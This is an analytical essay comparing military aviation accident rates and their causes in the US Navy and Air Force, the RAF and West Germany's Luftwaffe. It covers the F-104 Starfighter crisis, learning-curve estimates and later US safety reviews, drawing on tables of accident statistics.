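The naval accident rate fell by more than half between the start of 1958 and the end of 1963, the six years in Dunn's title. Dunn counts 1,106 major naval aviation accidents in the year before the first RAGs, with 613 aircraft destroyed and 358 people killed. The figure of 1,106 is uncertain because Rubel gives the same number for all the Crusaders ever involved in mishaps. This may be a coincidence, or one of the two figures may be a mistake.

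Dunn gives the overall fall in the rate but not the rate for each year. If the 1958 rate was no higher than the 1956 rate of 33.48, the rate had fallen below 17 by the end of 1963. The Air Force's rate had been below 10 since 1959.

The dates also limit what each reform can explain. The RAGs operated for most of the period, but NATOPS was in place only for the last two and a half years, and the three-level maintenance system came after it. The naval accident rate fell by more than a third between fiscal 1954 and 1956, before the first RAG existed.

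## Britain and West Germany in the jet transition, 1950–1975

The Royal Air Force (RAF) wrote off 507 aircraft in accidents in 1952, and 318 people died. It was moving to jets in the same years as the American services, but it did not fly from carriers. West Germany, which founded its air force only in 1956, moved to jets several years later. The American record suggests that a service's accidents depended on how fast it expanded and how well it trained its crews, as well as on its aircraft. Britain and West Germany provide a test of this because their air forces were organized differently and used their jets differently.

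### The RAF's early jets

Wing Commander Colin Cummings, who once worked in the RAF's flight safety directorate, gave the yearly losses in a talk hosted on the RAF Museum's website.

| Year | Aircraft written off | Deaths | Deaths per ten aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 1,014 | 677 | 6.7 |
| 1950 | 380 | 238 | 6.3 |
| 1951 | 490 | 280 | 5.7 |
| 1952 | 507 | 318 | 6.3 |
| 1953 | 483 | 333 | 6.9 |
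| 1954 | 452 | 283 | 6.3 |
| 1955 | 305 | 182 | 6.0 |
| 1956 | 270 | 150 | 5.6 |
| 1958 | 128 | 87 | 6.8 |
| 1960 | 80 | 46 | 5.8 |
| 1970 | 36 | 25 | 6.9 |
| 1975 | 21 | 17 | 8.1 |

The early figures somewhat overstate the number of serious crashes, because the RAF had so many spare aircraft after the war that it sometimes scrapped one it could have repaired.

RAF losses rose when the force expanded for the Korean War, and many of the aircraft lost were not jets. *Meteor Accident Statistics*, a post on a pilots' forum, lists the 1952 losses by type. They included 150 Meteors and 82 Vampires, the two main jet fighters. Together with a handful of other jets, these made up just under half of the total. The rest included 37 Harvard trainers and 32 Mosquitos, both propeller types.

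Fighter pilots still fared worst. In 1952, 94 of them died in Meteors, 40 in Vampires and seven in propeller-driven Hornets. At that rate, a pilot had a one-in-sixteen chance of dying within 18 months. Prime Minister Winston Churchill asked what the RAF was doing about the deaths. The Air Minister studied the problem and told him that the figures "are not abnormal and there is no cause for alarm".

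Crashes in the early jets were often fatal. A minister told Parliament that 65 RAF jets had crashed in the United Kingdom between January and late July 1952, killing 59 aircrew (Hansard, 1952). The first ejection by an RAF pilot had taken place only a year earlier, and many jets still had no ejection seats. Pilots bailing out of early Vampires were advised to roll the aircraft upside down and drop out.

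### Training on one engine

RAF pilots learned to fly on propeller aircraft until the late 1950s. The RAF could not organize proper jet conversion courses until mid-1949, when it received a two-seat Meteor. The courses were dangerous. Knifton's (2018) blog post *The Gloster Meteor at Hendon 2* retells a student's account of arriving at the Driffield training base and going to three funerals in eight days.

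One cause of accidents was practice at flying on one engine. The Meteor had an engine on each wing, so if one stopped, the other pushed its own side forward and swung the nose toward the dead engine. The pilot had to hold the aircraft straight with the rudder, which had no power assistance. At landing speed this took so much force that he could push himself out of position unless he had lowered his seat, braced his leg and tightened his straps. A rudder also becomes less effective as an aircraft slows, so a pilot who broke off a landing and increased power on the working engine could find himself unable to stop the swing, close to the ground. Only one engine drove the hydraulic pump, and if that engine was dead he might have to pump the wheels up by hand.

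Instructors made pilots practice flying on one engine because engines did fail, but the practice exposed them to the same danger at low altitude, where mistakes were hardest to correct. In May 1952 a Meteor crashed while approaching Finningley on one engine with its airbrakes still out (*Meteor F.4 VT145 near Finningley airfield*). Whether the exercise saved more pilots than it killed depends on how often engines failed. Cummings gives no figures for engine failures or for the pilots the exercise saved or killed.

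The Meteor could also go out of control with both engines running. Its wheels came down one after the other, which made the nose swing. If the airbrakes were out as well, the inner wing could stall, making the aircraft roll and dive. Pilots called this the "phantom dive".

An RAF pay rule led to some accidents. From 1950 officers up to group captain could draw flying pay, but only if they kept flying, so men in desk jobs flew aircraft they were out of practice on or barely knew. The RAF dropped the rule in the mid-1960s, when it had probably become cheaper to pay them regardless of whether they flew than to replace the aircraft they crashed.

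### What the RAF already had

British losses rose even though Britain already had several of the measures that Americans later credited for their own improvement. The RAF set up an accident prevention directorate around the start of 1944 and issued handling notes for each aircraft type. Most of its pilots held instrument ratings by the end of 1948, well before the US Navy's did.

The RAF downgraded its safety office in 1947 and again in 1950, which left a wing commander in charge. Cummings suggests that an officer of that rank would have had trouble telling a commander-in-chief that his approach to safety "left something to be desired". Accidents during the Korean War expansion led to a review, and a full Directorate of Flight Safety began work on January 1, 1956.

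Yearly losses had fallen 40 percent from their peak before the new directorate opened. The RAF was also getting smaller, so its accident rate must have fallen by less. The early improvement more likely came from the end of the rush, better training aircraft and growing experience with jets. The directorate may have helped with later improvement.

### West Germany's first jets

The Allies allowed Germany no military aviation for ten years after 1945. Vinke (2023), in *Crisis in de Luftwaffe tijdens de Koude Oorlog*, writes that many pilots in the new Luftwaffe were young men with no previous service, and that very few experienced pilots were available to lead them. Their first fighter-bomber was the American F-84F, a subsonic jet. Its accident rate was 160.6 in 1958 and 131.4 in 1959, and took four years to settle to between 20 and about 50. These figures, from a March 1966 report to parliament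 by its defense committee (Draeger, *Bericht des Verteidigungsausschusses (5. Ausschuß) über die Beratungen zum Waffensystem „Starfighter“*), include minor accidents, so they are higher than American rates for serious ones.

Commanders had warned that the build-up was too fast. In September 1961 two F-84Fs strayed over East Germany during an exercise and landed in West Berlin. Within hours the defense minister, Franz Josef Strauss, and the head of the Luftwaffe removed the pilots' wing commander, before anyone had investigated. The colonel who led the inquiry found no gross errors by the pilots and described the new principle of leadership as "first punish, then investigate". Lieutenant General Martin Harlinghausen blamed the rapid expansion, inexperienced pilots and poor training, and resigned.

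### The Starfighter

In 1958 West Germany chose the Lockheed F-104 Starfighter, a small single-engine interceptor that could fly at twice the speed of sound. The defense ministry wanted one aircraft to intercept bombers, take reconnaissance photographs and drop nuclear weapons. For these roles, the German version, the F-104G, gained a new radar, an autopilot, an inertial navigation system and two bombing computers (Esser and Ruff-Stahl, *An HFACS Analysis of German F-104 Starfighter Accidents*, 2020).

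The aircraft had its tailplane on top of the fin. If the pilot raised the nose too far, disturbed air from the front of the aircraft struck the tailplane and threw the nose up further. An automatic system shook the stick as a warning and then pushed it forward. Recovery, if it was possible at all, took a lot of height, and the Germans planned to fly much of the time at low level.

The Spectator's *Death and the Starfighter* (1970) reports that Strauss raised the F-104 order from 250 to 700 aircraft. The general staff had advised against bringing more than 250 of any type into service in five years. The article has some facts wrong (it puts the F-104 in the Korean War, before its first flight), but the pace was certainly fast, with eleven units converting to new aircraft in 1964 and 1965.

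One bad early accident had little to do with the aircraft. In June 1962 four F-104s were rehearsing formation aerobatics for a ceremony when the leader lost his bearings in cloud. The other three pilots, who had to keep their eyes on him, followed him into the ground, and all four died. Günther Rall, a wartime ace who later commanded the Luftwaffe, was watching. In *Mein Flugbuch*, he says the decisive mistake came before takeoff, and he thinks the F-104 was unsuited to such flying. He also blames time pressure for rushed conversion training. West Germany then moved much of the training to Arizona.

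| Year | German F-104s lost | Pilots killed | Accident rate (all accidents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 2 | 0 | 86.2 |
| 1962 | 7 | 6 | 133.8 |
| 1963 | 0 | 0 | 10.6 |
| 1964 | 10 | 3 | 55.9 |
| 1965 | 26 | 16 | 87.7 |
| 1966 | 22 | 13 | 44.1 (January–May) |
| 1967 | 13 | 3 | – |
| 1968 | 19 | 10 | – |
| 1969 | 16 | 9 | – |
| 1970 | 17 | 6 | – |

*Losses and deaths counted from the online list GAF crashes, which includes training in Arizona. Three of the 1968 losses were fires on the ground. Rates from Draeger and, for 1966, the defense ministry.*

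The committee found no typical Starfighter accident. Of the 26 losses in 1965, investigators attributed six to the pilot, eight to technical faults, and seven to weather, airfield equipment and other causes. Five cases were still open. Hardly any specific cause appeared twice, so no single repair would have stopped the crashes.

A shortage of mechanics recurs in much of the evidence. Conscripts filled too many of the technical posts and could only fetch and carry under the supervision of trained men. Bases had indoor space for 15 to 20 aircraft but needed space for 42, so Starfighters full of electronics stood outside in winter. With fewer working aircraft, pilots flew fewer hours and gained less experience. First Lieutenant Arndt, who ejected over the North Sea in July 1966 and drowned, had flown the Starfighter for 178 hours, 33 of them in the previous three months, according to a Bundestag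 paper on his death.

### The crisis and Steinhoff's reforms

By March 1966 the losses had become a national scandal. West Germany had lost 51 Starfighters and 27 pilots when the opposition Social Democrats confronted the government in a televised debate that month (NZPA-Reuter's *German Starfighter Row*). That summer the Luftwaffe's commander, Werner Panitzki, lost his post after saying that politics had driven the purchase. Lieutenant General Johannes Steinhoff, a wartime ace, replaced him in September.

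Time's *West Germany*, an article on the 100th crash, credits Steinhoff with tighter control of the program, more maintenance by private industry and over 2,000 design and safety changes. He also told his pilots to "fly, fly, fly", and their average experience rose from fewer than 200 hours to between 500 and 1,000. But in December 1966 he restricted flying after a crash that investigators had not yet explained (The Press' *Starfighters Grounded* (1966)).

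Control mattered because responsibility had been divided. A safety change had to go through design approval, purchasing and fitting, which manufacturers told the committee could take three years.

The recovery began before Steinhoff took over. The accident rate for the first five months of 1966 was 44.1, down from 78.1 a year earlier. The defense minister's reply in the Bundestag's *Flugsicherheit in der Bundeswehr* (1966) shows that by July pilots were using simulators far more, company technicians had begun to join the wings, and the ministry had centralized accident investigation. The ministry had also sold 165 surplus aircraft, which freed mechanics for the F-104.

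The same reply says that teams had already put a stronger rocket in the ejection seats of 158 aircraft. Spangdahlem Air Base's *F-104 Germany's widow maker* says Steinhoff partly grounded the fleet to install new seats. The British Martin-Baker seat came later, and no German pilot used one in an F-104 until September 1968. About six pilots died for every ten aircraft lost in 1965–66, and between four and five in 1969–70. The seats probably explain some of this drop, but half of the pilots who died in 1965 had flown into the ground or the sea or lost their bearings in cloud, often with no time to eject.

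Time gives the crash rate as 83.6 per 100,000 flying hours in 1965 and 10.8 by the 100th crash, in the late 1960s. The rate did fall, but probably by less than this. The 1965 figure is close to the official rate for all accidents, including minor ones. The later figure looks too low, since 16 losses a year at that rate would require about 148,000 flying hours, more than twice the type's yearly average in German service. Esser and Ruff-Stahl put the later German rate at 15 to 20.

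### The same aircraft in other air forces

| Air force | F-104s lost | Losses per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| United States | – | 30.6 |
| Canada | 110 of 238 | – |
| Belgium | 41 of 112 | – |
| West Germany | 292 of 916 | 14.8 |
| Norway | 6 | 10.7 |
| Spain | 0 | 0 |

The American figure comes from Esser and Ruff-Stahl, and the Canadian and Belgian ones from STRASAM's *The Technical Evolution, Global Inventories and Logistical Structure of the F-104 Starfighter*. The German rate is calculated from the 1,975,646 flying hours recorded in Peitzmeier's *German Wings Starfighter losses*. Historic Wings (2012) reports Norway's six losses in 56,000 hours. The share of each fleet lost is weaker evidence than the rates, because some fleets flew far longer than others.

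The American rate suggests that German inexperience was not the only cause of the F-104 crashes. The US Air Force had plenty of experienced pilots, yet its F-104s crashed more often per hour than any of the other fighters of the period that Esser and Ruff-Stahl compare. Engine trouble accounted for nearly a third of that rate. A Canadian study found that the engine was the main cause of Canada's crashes, and Steinhoff sent the results to Panitzki in October 1965 (Archivportal-D's *Korrespondenzen, Statistiken*). The Phantom used two engines of the same family and had very few engine-related accidents, so much of the F-104's danger came from having only one.

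Losses also depended on the mission. Spain used its Starfighters for high-altitude air defense, the job Lockheed had designed them for. Canada's pilots were experienced, but they flew theirs low over Europe on strike and reconnaissance missions and lost nearly half of them. Pilots flying low have little time to deal with a failed engine, and their engines are more likely to take in birds. Of 69 German accidents from 1978 to 1986 with a known cause, 28 began with an engine failure, and 11 of those failures followed a bird strike.

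Historic Wings credits the Norwegian and Spanish records to excellent training and experienced personnel. That may be right, but Spain's fleet was small enough that luck may also have contributed. An air force that flew 15,000 hours at the German lifetime rate would expect about two losses, but would have roughly one chance in nine of losing none. Bad weather does not fully explain Germany's losses, since 43 of its 298 write-offs belonged to the training unit in Arizona.

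The F-84 is the best evidence against blaming the F-104 Starfighter alone. Germany lost 202 of its 558 F-84s, a larger share than of its F-104s, and the public hardly protested. Both types had very high accident rates while the Luftwaffe was learning to use them. Claas Siano's archival study, *Die Luftwaffe und der Starfighter*, concludes that the Starfighter crisis was mainly self-inflicted and that the aircraft had overburdened the Luftwaffe's organization.

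Esser and Ruff-Stahl read the original files and found even the reports from the 1960s thorough, fair and mostly free of pilot-blaming, so poor investigation was not the main failing. After the second F-104 crash, in September 1961, investigators recommended fitting a flight data recorder, but the first F-104s did not receive one until 1974, and only 50 ever did.

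## How much each change contributed to the fall

West Germany's F-84Fs became much safer within four years, and many other types also became safer as squadrons got used to them. But familiarity cannot fully explain why American accident rates fell about thirtyfold. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, the services also bought better aircraft and fewer new types, reformed their training and accident investigations, and spent long periods without a major war.

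### Five explanations

Each explanation implies something different about what the accident figures should look like.

| Main cause of the fall | What the figures should show |
|---|---|
| Better institutions (safety centers, standard training, manuals) | Rates drop soon after a reform, on old and new aircraft alike |
| Better aircraft | Each generation is safer than the last after the same amount of flying |
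| Accumulated experience | Each type's rate falls as its hours add up, and the next new type starts high again |
| Fewer new types | The overall rate falls as introductions slow, even if no single type does better than before |
| Calmer times | Rates fall after wars and rapid expansions, and rise when new ones begin |

The explanations overlap, so their shares of the fall do not have to add up to 100 percent. For example, a safety center helps squadrons learn more from each hour flown.

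### Two fighters over their careers

The Air Force Safety Center, the counterpart to the Navy's center in Norfolk, publishes a yearly record for each type of aircraft. It lists the number destroyed in accidents, the hours flown, and the cumulative hours flown since the type entered service.

Engineers often describe improvement with a learning curve, in which a rate falls by the same percentage each time cumulative experience doubles. The F-86 Sabre, the Air Force's best fighter in the Korean War, at first fit this pattern poorly. In both 1950 and 1953, 43 aircraft were destroyed per 100,000 flight hours, although cumulative hours had risen almost elevenfold, or more than three doublings.

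Then the rate began to fall, and by 1959 it was 15. Cumulative hours rose a little less than sixfold in those six years, or about 2.5 doublings. The share of the rate that remained after each doubling was therefore:

(15 ÷ 43)^(1 ÷ 2.5) = 0.66

That is a fall of about 34 percent per doubling. If the F-86 had improved that quickly from 1950, its destroyed rate would have been about 10 by 1953.

The F-100's destroyed rate fell by about 18 percent per doubling from 1956 to 1963. The manufacturer had fitted the larger tail that cured inertia coupling before then, so the 18 percent doesn't include the effect of the aircraft's best-known repair.

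With each doubling of cumulative flying hours, the F-86's accident rate appears to have fallen almost twice as much as the F-100's, but the difference depends on the starting year. From 1950 to 1959, the F-86's cumulative hours rose about sixtyfold, or six doublings, and its accident rate fell from 43 to 15. That is a fall of only 16 percent per doubling, slightly less than the F-100's. Such percentages are useful for describing an aircraft type's record, but they are not fixed properties of the aircraft or the air force.

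The flat years suggest that hours alone did not make the F-86 safer. The most likely reason the rate stayed flat is the war. The destroyed rate excludes combat losses, but a wartime air force trains pilots in a hurry and forms new squadrons, and new models such as the F-86E were also arriving. Cumulative hours measure how much flying the Air Force could have learned from, but the average pilot's experience may have dropped as new pilots joined.

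The fall in the accident rate after 1953 has several possible causes. By then squadrons knew the aircraft better, the war had ended, and the Air Force was checking its crews against standard procedures and had a large safety directorate. Cumulative flying hours always go up with time, so a learning curve's estimate of the effect of experience includes the effect of anything else that improved in the same years.

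### Four fighters after 800,000 hours

Comparing aircraft types after the same amount of flying removes one of these difficulties. Four Air Force fighters each reached about 800,000 cumulative flight hours, in different decades.

| Aircraft | Year | Engines | Destroyed rate that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-86 | 1953 | 1 | 43 |
| F-100 | 1958 | 1 | 26 |
| F-15 | 1983 | 2 | 3.5 |
| F-16 | 1985 | 1 | 5 |

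*Aircraft destroyed per 100,000 flying hours. Figures from the Air Force Safety Center.*

The Air Force had as much experience with the F-86 in 1953 as it had with the F-15 thirty years later, but it was losing F-86s about 12 times as often. If experience with each type had been the main cause of the fall, the loss rates would be similar. The F-15's second engine cannot explain the gap, since the single-engine F-16 had nearly as low a loss rate. In a year of 200,000 flying hours, a rate of 5 losses per 100,000 hours means ten lost aircraft and a rate of 3.5 means seven, a difference that chance could easily produce.

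The F-86 compares badly with the F-16 even in a later year than 1953, which was a war year. In 1959, after six more years of improvement, the F-86 was still losing 15 aircraft per 100,000 hours. That was three times the F-16's rate in 1985, even though the F-16 had flown far fewer hours.

The Air Force therefore started each generation of fighters from a better position than the one before, and part of the reason must be engineering. The makers of the F-100 learned during its career that a fast jet needed dampers, backup hydraulics and a tail large enough for rapid rolls, so the designers of the F-15 and F-16 knew this from the beginning. The F-16's flight computer also limits how far the pilot can raise the nose, the movement that led to the F-100's "Sabre dance".

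But the pilots of 1983 also had better simulators and training, mechanics had better test equipment, and the Air Force had three more decades of accident reports, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the aircraft from that of the organization flying it. The best test would be to give the same aircraft to two different organizations, and the F-104 comes close. Its loss rate in American service was about three times its rate in Norwegian service, which reflects differences in mission as well as skill. The gap between the F-86 and the later fighters is larger, at eight- to twelvefold, which suggests that better aircraft account for a good deal of it. However, air forces flying the F-104 in the same decades shared many methods, so the F-104 comparison may understate the effect of organization.

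### How a new type raises the overall rate

A service's overall accident rate can rise while each of its aircraft types becomes safer. In an invented example, an air force flies 100,000 hours a year and is replacing an old fighter with a new one.

| | Old type | New type | Whole force |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Year 1** hours | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Aircraft destroyed | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Destroyed rate | 20 | 60 | 24 |
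| **Year 2** hours | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Aircraft destroyed | 9 | 25 | 34 |
| Destroyed rate | 18 | 50 | 34 |

Both types improved in the second year, but the force lost ten more aircraft because it did more of its flying in the new and more dangerous type. If it had kept all its pilots in the old type, it would have lost 18.

Some naval aircraft types had accident rates high enough to have this effect even in small numbers. The F-8 Crusader had 243.9 accidents per 100,000 flight hours in its first year. At that rate, a service that did 1 percent of its flying in the F-8 would have 2.4 accidents per 100,000 total flight hours from that aircraft alone, more than the overall naval accident rate in 1997.

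Buying many types also leaves a service with less experience in each. If a service flies a million hours in one type, that type gets about 2.3 more doublings of flying hours than each of five types would if they split those hours evenly. If accident rates fell 18 percent per doubling, as the F-100's did, each of the five types would end up with a rate about 1.6 times as high as the single type's. With the F-86's 34 percent, the rate would be about 2.6 times as high. The calculation probably overstates the difference, because it assumes that squadrons learn nothing from one type that helps with another.

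This effect is large, but it could not account for the whole fall even if every type had followed the F-86's steeper curve. The naval rate also more than halved between 1958 and 1963, while the Navy was still introducing difficult new aircraft, so a slower flow of new types can explain much more of the improvement after the mid-1960s than before then.

### Statistical studies of peacetime losses

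The Air Force needed to know how many aircraft to buy to replace those it would lose in accidents. RAND, a research institute that did much of its work for the Air Force, studied the problem in the 1960s. Mooz (1966), in *Relationships for Estimating Peacetime Aircraft Attrition*, found that a simple equation could describe the losses of a given type and model as its flying hours added up. A planner could then extend the equation's curve to estimate total losses after any number of hours.

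The F-100, for example, had a destroyed-aircraft rate of 26 per 100,000 flight hours when the fleet had flown about 800,000 hours. If that rate fell by 18 percent as total hours doubled, it would reach about 21 at 1.6 million hours, and the Air Force would lose roughly 185 aircraft in between.

A new type has no losses from which to draw a curve, so Mooz used the losses of earlier aircraft with the same kind of mission and, for fighters, the same number of engines. Mooz related those losses to the date of each type's first flight. That date helps with forecasting only if losses at the same stage differ between generations, as they did for the four fighters above. The method uses the date to represent progress in general, so it does not distinguish the contribution of engineers from that of instructors.

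Ten years later, Mooz (1976), in *A Second Look at Relationships for Estimating Peacetime Aircraft Attrition*, checked the method against 12 more years of Air Force data. By then, the Air Force had written the estimating methods into its official publications. Mooz found that the loss rates of individual types still fell continually over their flying lives. The F-86's flat years do not contradict this, because a curve fitted to a type's total losses smooths over a few bad years. Those years matter little for ordering replacement aircraft, but they are among the most informative for explaining why the rate fell.

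Kamins (1968), in *Jet Fighter Accident/Attrition Rates in Peacetime*, came closer to examining causes. He compared the effects of landing speed, number of engines, similarity to an earlier model, and age across every jet fighter that the Air Force had used substantially by 1963.

He found that jet fighters became more reliable with years of service, but only as long as the Air Force kept up routine, comprehensive maintenance and kept improving the aircraft. This weakens the case for treating experience and institutions as competing explanations. An air force gets safer with use if someone records the faults, designs the repairs and makes sure squadrons carry them out, but an aircraft type that flies for years without this work may improve very little.

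Kamins also found that a second engine might be no more beneficial than having the same company carry over a lot of technical experience from one model to the next. A company that had already built a jet fighter could avoid repeating its mistakes in the next one. This is some evidence that the Air Force's practice of developing a successful fighter through several models was better than the Navy's postwar practice of trying many designs from many manufacturers.

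Pilots' experience did not always carry over so well. Rubel writes that when the Navy introduced the A-3 Skywarrior, a large carrier-based jet bomber, it assigned both carrier pilots and senior pilots from land-based patrol squadrons to fly it. After the former patrol pilots had a series of accidents and difficulties, the commander of the Sixth Fleet wrote to the Chief of Naval Operations recommending that only carrier-trained pilots fly the plane.

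In Kamins's analysis, landing speed mattered less than either a second engine or a company's experience. Faster landings were certainly dangerous for pilots who had learned on propeller aircraft, but his study compared jet fighters only with each other, so it provides little evidence about the move from propellers to jets.

He also found that material failures had become more important in jet fighter accidents over the previous 20 years. Better training could explain this, because broken parts cause a larger share of accidents when pilots make fewer mistakes. But jets also had more parts that could break, and investigators may have become less ready to attribute accidents to pilot error. The Navy estimated that human error contributed to about 80 percent of its accidents throughout, which suggests that the share involving human error did not fall. Both claims can be true, because an accident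 in which a part breaks and the pilot then makes a mistake can count toward both totals.

A recent study, *Influence of Personnel Factors on Air Force Fighter Mishaps via Bayesian Regression*, compared groups of Air Force pilots who flew different types of fighter. When a group's pilots had flown 10 more hours in the past year, its rate of reportable flight accidents was on average 5 percent lower. That rate includes the less serious Class B and C accidents as well as Class A.

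An extra 60 flying hours a year per pilot would be associated with an accident rate about 26 percent lower, which would save many aircraft. But a thirtyfold fall from extra flying alone would take about 660 more hours a year, several times what a fighter pilot normally flies. The link may also not be entirely causal, because a squadron whose aircraft are in good condition can fly more hours and would probably have fewer accidents anyway.

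### Wars and calmer times

Rapid expansion for the Korean War made flying more dangerous. British losses peaked in 1952 and fell afterward, and the F-86's accident rate began to fall once the war ended. The Defense Department's overall rate rose briefly in the mid-1960s, as the United States entered the Vietnam War in force.

But if peace had been the main cause of the long decline, the accident rate would have risen with each new burden on the services. According to Mehuron, the American armed forces set new records for aviation safety in fiscal 1996 despite an unusually high pace of operations, many deployments abroad and continued upheaval from restructuring.

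The Congressional Research Service found it unclear whether a high pace of operations causes accidents, as is often claimed, or whether the age of aircraft does. A busy squadron gets more practice but also more fatigue, and the two effects may partly cancel. Wars and expansions seem to explain why the accident rate rose or stalled in certain years much better than they explain why it ended so low.

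### Dunn's ranking and Rubel's Hornet

Dunn ranked the causes of the Navy's improvement in his talk at the Pritzker Military Museum and Library. His most important group contained these changes:

- the Flatley report and the safety center
- the replacement air groups
- the NATOPS manuals and the maintenance program
- the new way of choosing commanders
- angled decks, steam catapults and optical landing systems

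He ranked the safety center first among them for its effect on safety, and the replacement air groups second. He ranked aviation medicine and human factors, the change to jets, and simulators below this group. He called aircraft design and better equipment "very important" but listed them separately because all of aviation benefited from them.

Dunn's ranking is therefore more useful for explaining what was special about the Navy than for estimating how much each change lowered the accident rate, since a change that also helped the Air Force and the airlines could still be the largest cause of the fall. When an audience member asked about technology, Dunn said its role had been "quite big" and that he had perhaps not dwelt on it enough.

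Nobody has measured the safety center's effect, and Dunn once commanded it. The center could lower the accident rate only by getting other people to change something, such as a cockpit socket or a training course, so they share the credit. The Royal Air Force's losses had also fallen a long way before its new safety directorate opened. Kamins's finding is the better argument for Dunn's choice, because it implies that years of flying make an aircraft safer only if an organization acts on what goes wrong.

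Dunn also thought the falling number of new types mattered. In his chart, 28 Navy and Marine Corps aircraft made their first flights in the 1950s, fewer did so in each later period, and the accident rate fell alongside. Rubel's lower count covers only fighters. The invented air force above shows why the connection is plausible, but the chart is weak evidence for it because simulators, radios and engines also improved steadily over the same half-century, and a chart of any of them would have matched the accident rate about as well.

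Rubel emphasizes the aircraft, and thinks the Navy's troubles with jets lasted until the F/A-18 Hornet arrived in 1983. He writes that until the F-14 Tomcat retired, the Navy's carrier aircraft were "with few exceptions, hard to fly and maintain".

However, the naval accident rate fell a long way before the Hornet. It fell sevenfold between 1953 and 1975 and almost fourfold between 1975 and 1997, although the 1989 rule change makes the second fall look somewhat larger. The Navy cut its rate by 49 accidents per 100,000 hours between 1953 and 1997, and 44 of those 49 were gone by 1975. Most of the improvement, measured in aircraft and lives saved, came while the Navy was flying the difficult jets that Rubel describes. His claim holds up better as an explanation of why the Navy took so long to catch up with the Air Force, because he measures success by the gap between the two services, which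 could stay open while both rates fell.

Rubel and Dunn also disagree less than they seem to. Carrier aircraft gradually became more versatile, and Rubel calls the F/A-18 Hornet a true "strike-fighter", able to do the work of both a fighter and a bomber, so a carrier with Hornets needed fewer types of aircraft. The Hornet was a safer design, and it also let the Navy concentrate its training, spare parts and experience on one aircraft, as Dunn would have wanted. We cannot tell from the fall in the accident rate after 1983 whether the safer design or this concentration mattered more.

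### Reforms that arrived together

The Navy made most of its changes within about 12 years and applied them to nearly everyone. It approved replacement air groups for both coasts on the same day, so there was never one fleet with them and another without them to compare. Dunn, in *Comprehensive Review Ignores Others' Lessons Learned*, recommended that the Navy's surface fleet adopt a list of naval aviation's reforms, including more intensive training, a professional supply system, more realistic simulators and attention to human factors. That is reasonable advice from someone who saw all of the reforms work together, but it doesn't help a service that can adopt only two or three of them decide which to choose.

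The replacement air groups and the NATOPS manuals can't explain the fall in the naval rate between fiscal 1954 and 1956, because they came later. A slower introduction of new aircraft can't explain it either, because new types were still arriving quickly. The angled deck may have contributed, but it is unlikely to explain the whole fall. Even if carrier flying was five times as dangerous as other flying, the new decks would have had to prevent about two-thirds of all carrier accidents, and the Navy was still rebuilding its carriers at the time. The end of the Korean War expansion and growing familiarity with jets probably caused much of the fall, and Flatley's larger safety office may have helped.

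The best evidence on any single reform is still the Navy's 1959 comparison of pilots on the same six jet types. Squadron-trained pilots had about 2.7 times the accident rate of replacement air group graduates. The ratio would be about 1.3 if the graduates had flown only half as many hours.

These figures allow a very rough estimate. Suppose the new training cut the naval rate by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7, and concentrating on fewer types cut it by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6, as in the example of one type against five. If the two effects were independent, together they would have cut the rate by a factor of 2 to 7. The rate fell sevenfold from 1953 to 1975. Training and fewer types might therefore explain anywhere from well under half of the fall to nearly all of it, with better aircraft, ships and procedures accounting for the rest. The high end is unlikely, because it would mean that the angled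 deck and more reliable engines contributed almost nothing.

Later reformers had better statistics but also struggled to separate the effects of individual changes. In 1998 the Naval Strike and Air Warfare Center, which trains the Navy's air wings for advanced combat, had a sudden rise in Class A accidents. It reviewed earlier accidents using a system for classifying human errors, then introduced several safety measures at once. *Carrier Air Wing Mishap Reduction Using a Human Factors Classification System* compared the ten years before these measures with the ten years after and found that the combined accident rate for the center and the fleet was 27 percent lower in the later period.

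The study did not compare these squadrons with similar ones that went without the measures over the same ten years. The accident rate might have fallen anyway, as it had for most of the previous four decades. In addition, the center acted because of an unusually bad year, and a bad year is usually followed by a better one even if nobody does anything.

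## Progress, drone losses and a new rise, 1975–2026

In the spring of 1995 several American military aircraft crashed within a few weeks, killing more than a dozen people. Representative Ike Skelton asked Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to review the military's aviation safety record. GAO's *Military Aircraft Safety* (1996) showed that military flying had become much safer over the previous two decades.

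| All services, flight mishaps | Fiscal 1975 | Fiscal 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Class A mishaps | 309 | 76 |
| Deaths | 285 | 85 |
| Aircraft destroyed | 221 | 67 |
| Class A rate | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| Navy and Marine Corps | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Air Force | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Army | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Destroyed rate | 3.1 | 1.3 |

*Rates per 100,000 flying hours. Figures from GAO.*

The Class A rate fell by 65 percent, and the higher damage threshold of 1989 accounts for only a little of that. The rate of destroyed aircraft, which does not depend on the threshold, fell by 58 percent.

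Accidents also became harder to explain as they became rarer. In 1954 the Navy and Marine Corps lost about two aircraft a day, so a sudden rise in losses would have shown up within weeks. In 1995 all the services together had about three serious accidents every two weeks. The services' statisticians told GAO that with so few cases they could hardly link any factor to the accident rate.

### Sorting human error

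GAO found that human error contributed to 73 percent of Class A flight mishaps in fiscal 1994 and 1995. William Beusse, who worked on the review, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that human error had not necessarily started the trouble in each case. Often something else went wrong first, and a pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic missed a chance to stop it. In May 1995 an F-15 crashed just after takeoff from Spangdahlem in Germany, killing the pilot. According to Air Force officials, one mechanic had installed two flight-control rods incorrectly and another had missed the mistake in a required inspection. The Air Force put both mechanics on trial for negligent homicide.

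The services later adopted the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), a standard list of codes that prompts investigators to look beyond the last person who made a mistake. Its four levels cover the unsafe act, the conditions that made it more likely, supervision, and the wider organization. If a tired pilot misjudged a night landing, for example, an investigator could record the misjudgment, the fatigue, the commander's decision to send him, and the staff shortage that left no one else to send.

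Congress created a commission to study military accidents after a series of deadly crashes in 2017 and 2018. The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety's *Report to the President and the Congress of the United States* (2020) covers every Class A report from fiscal 2013 to 2018. Unsafe acts made up 43 percent of the codes in those reports, preconditions 38 percent, organization 10 percent and supervision 9 percent. The most common code was "Procedure Not Followed Correctly". These figures may understate the part played by supervision and organization, because investigators can often prove that a pilot skipped a step but find it harder to tie a staff shortage to one crash.

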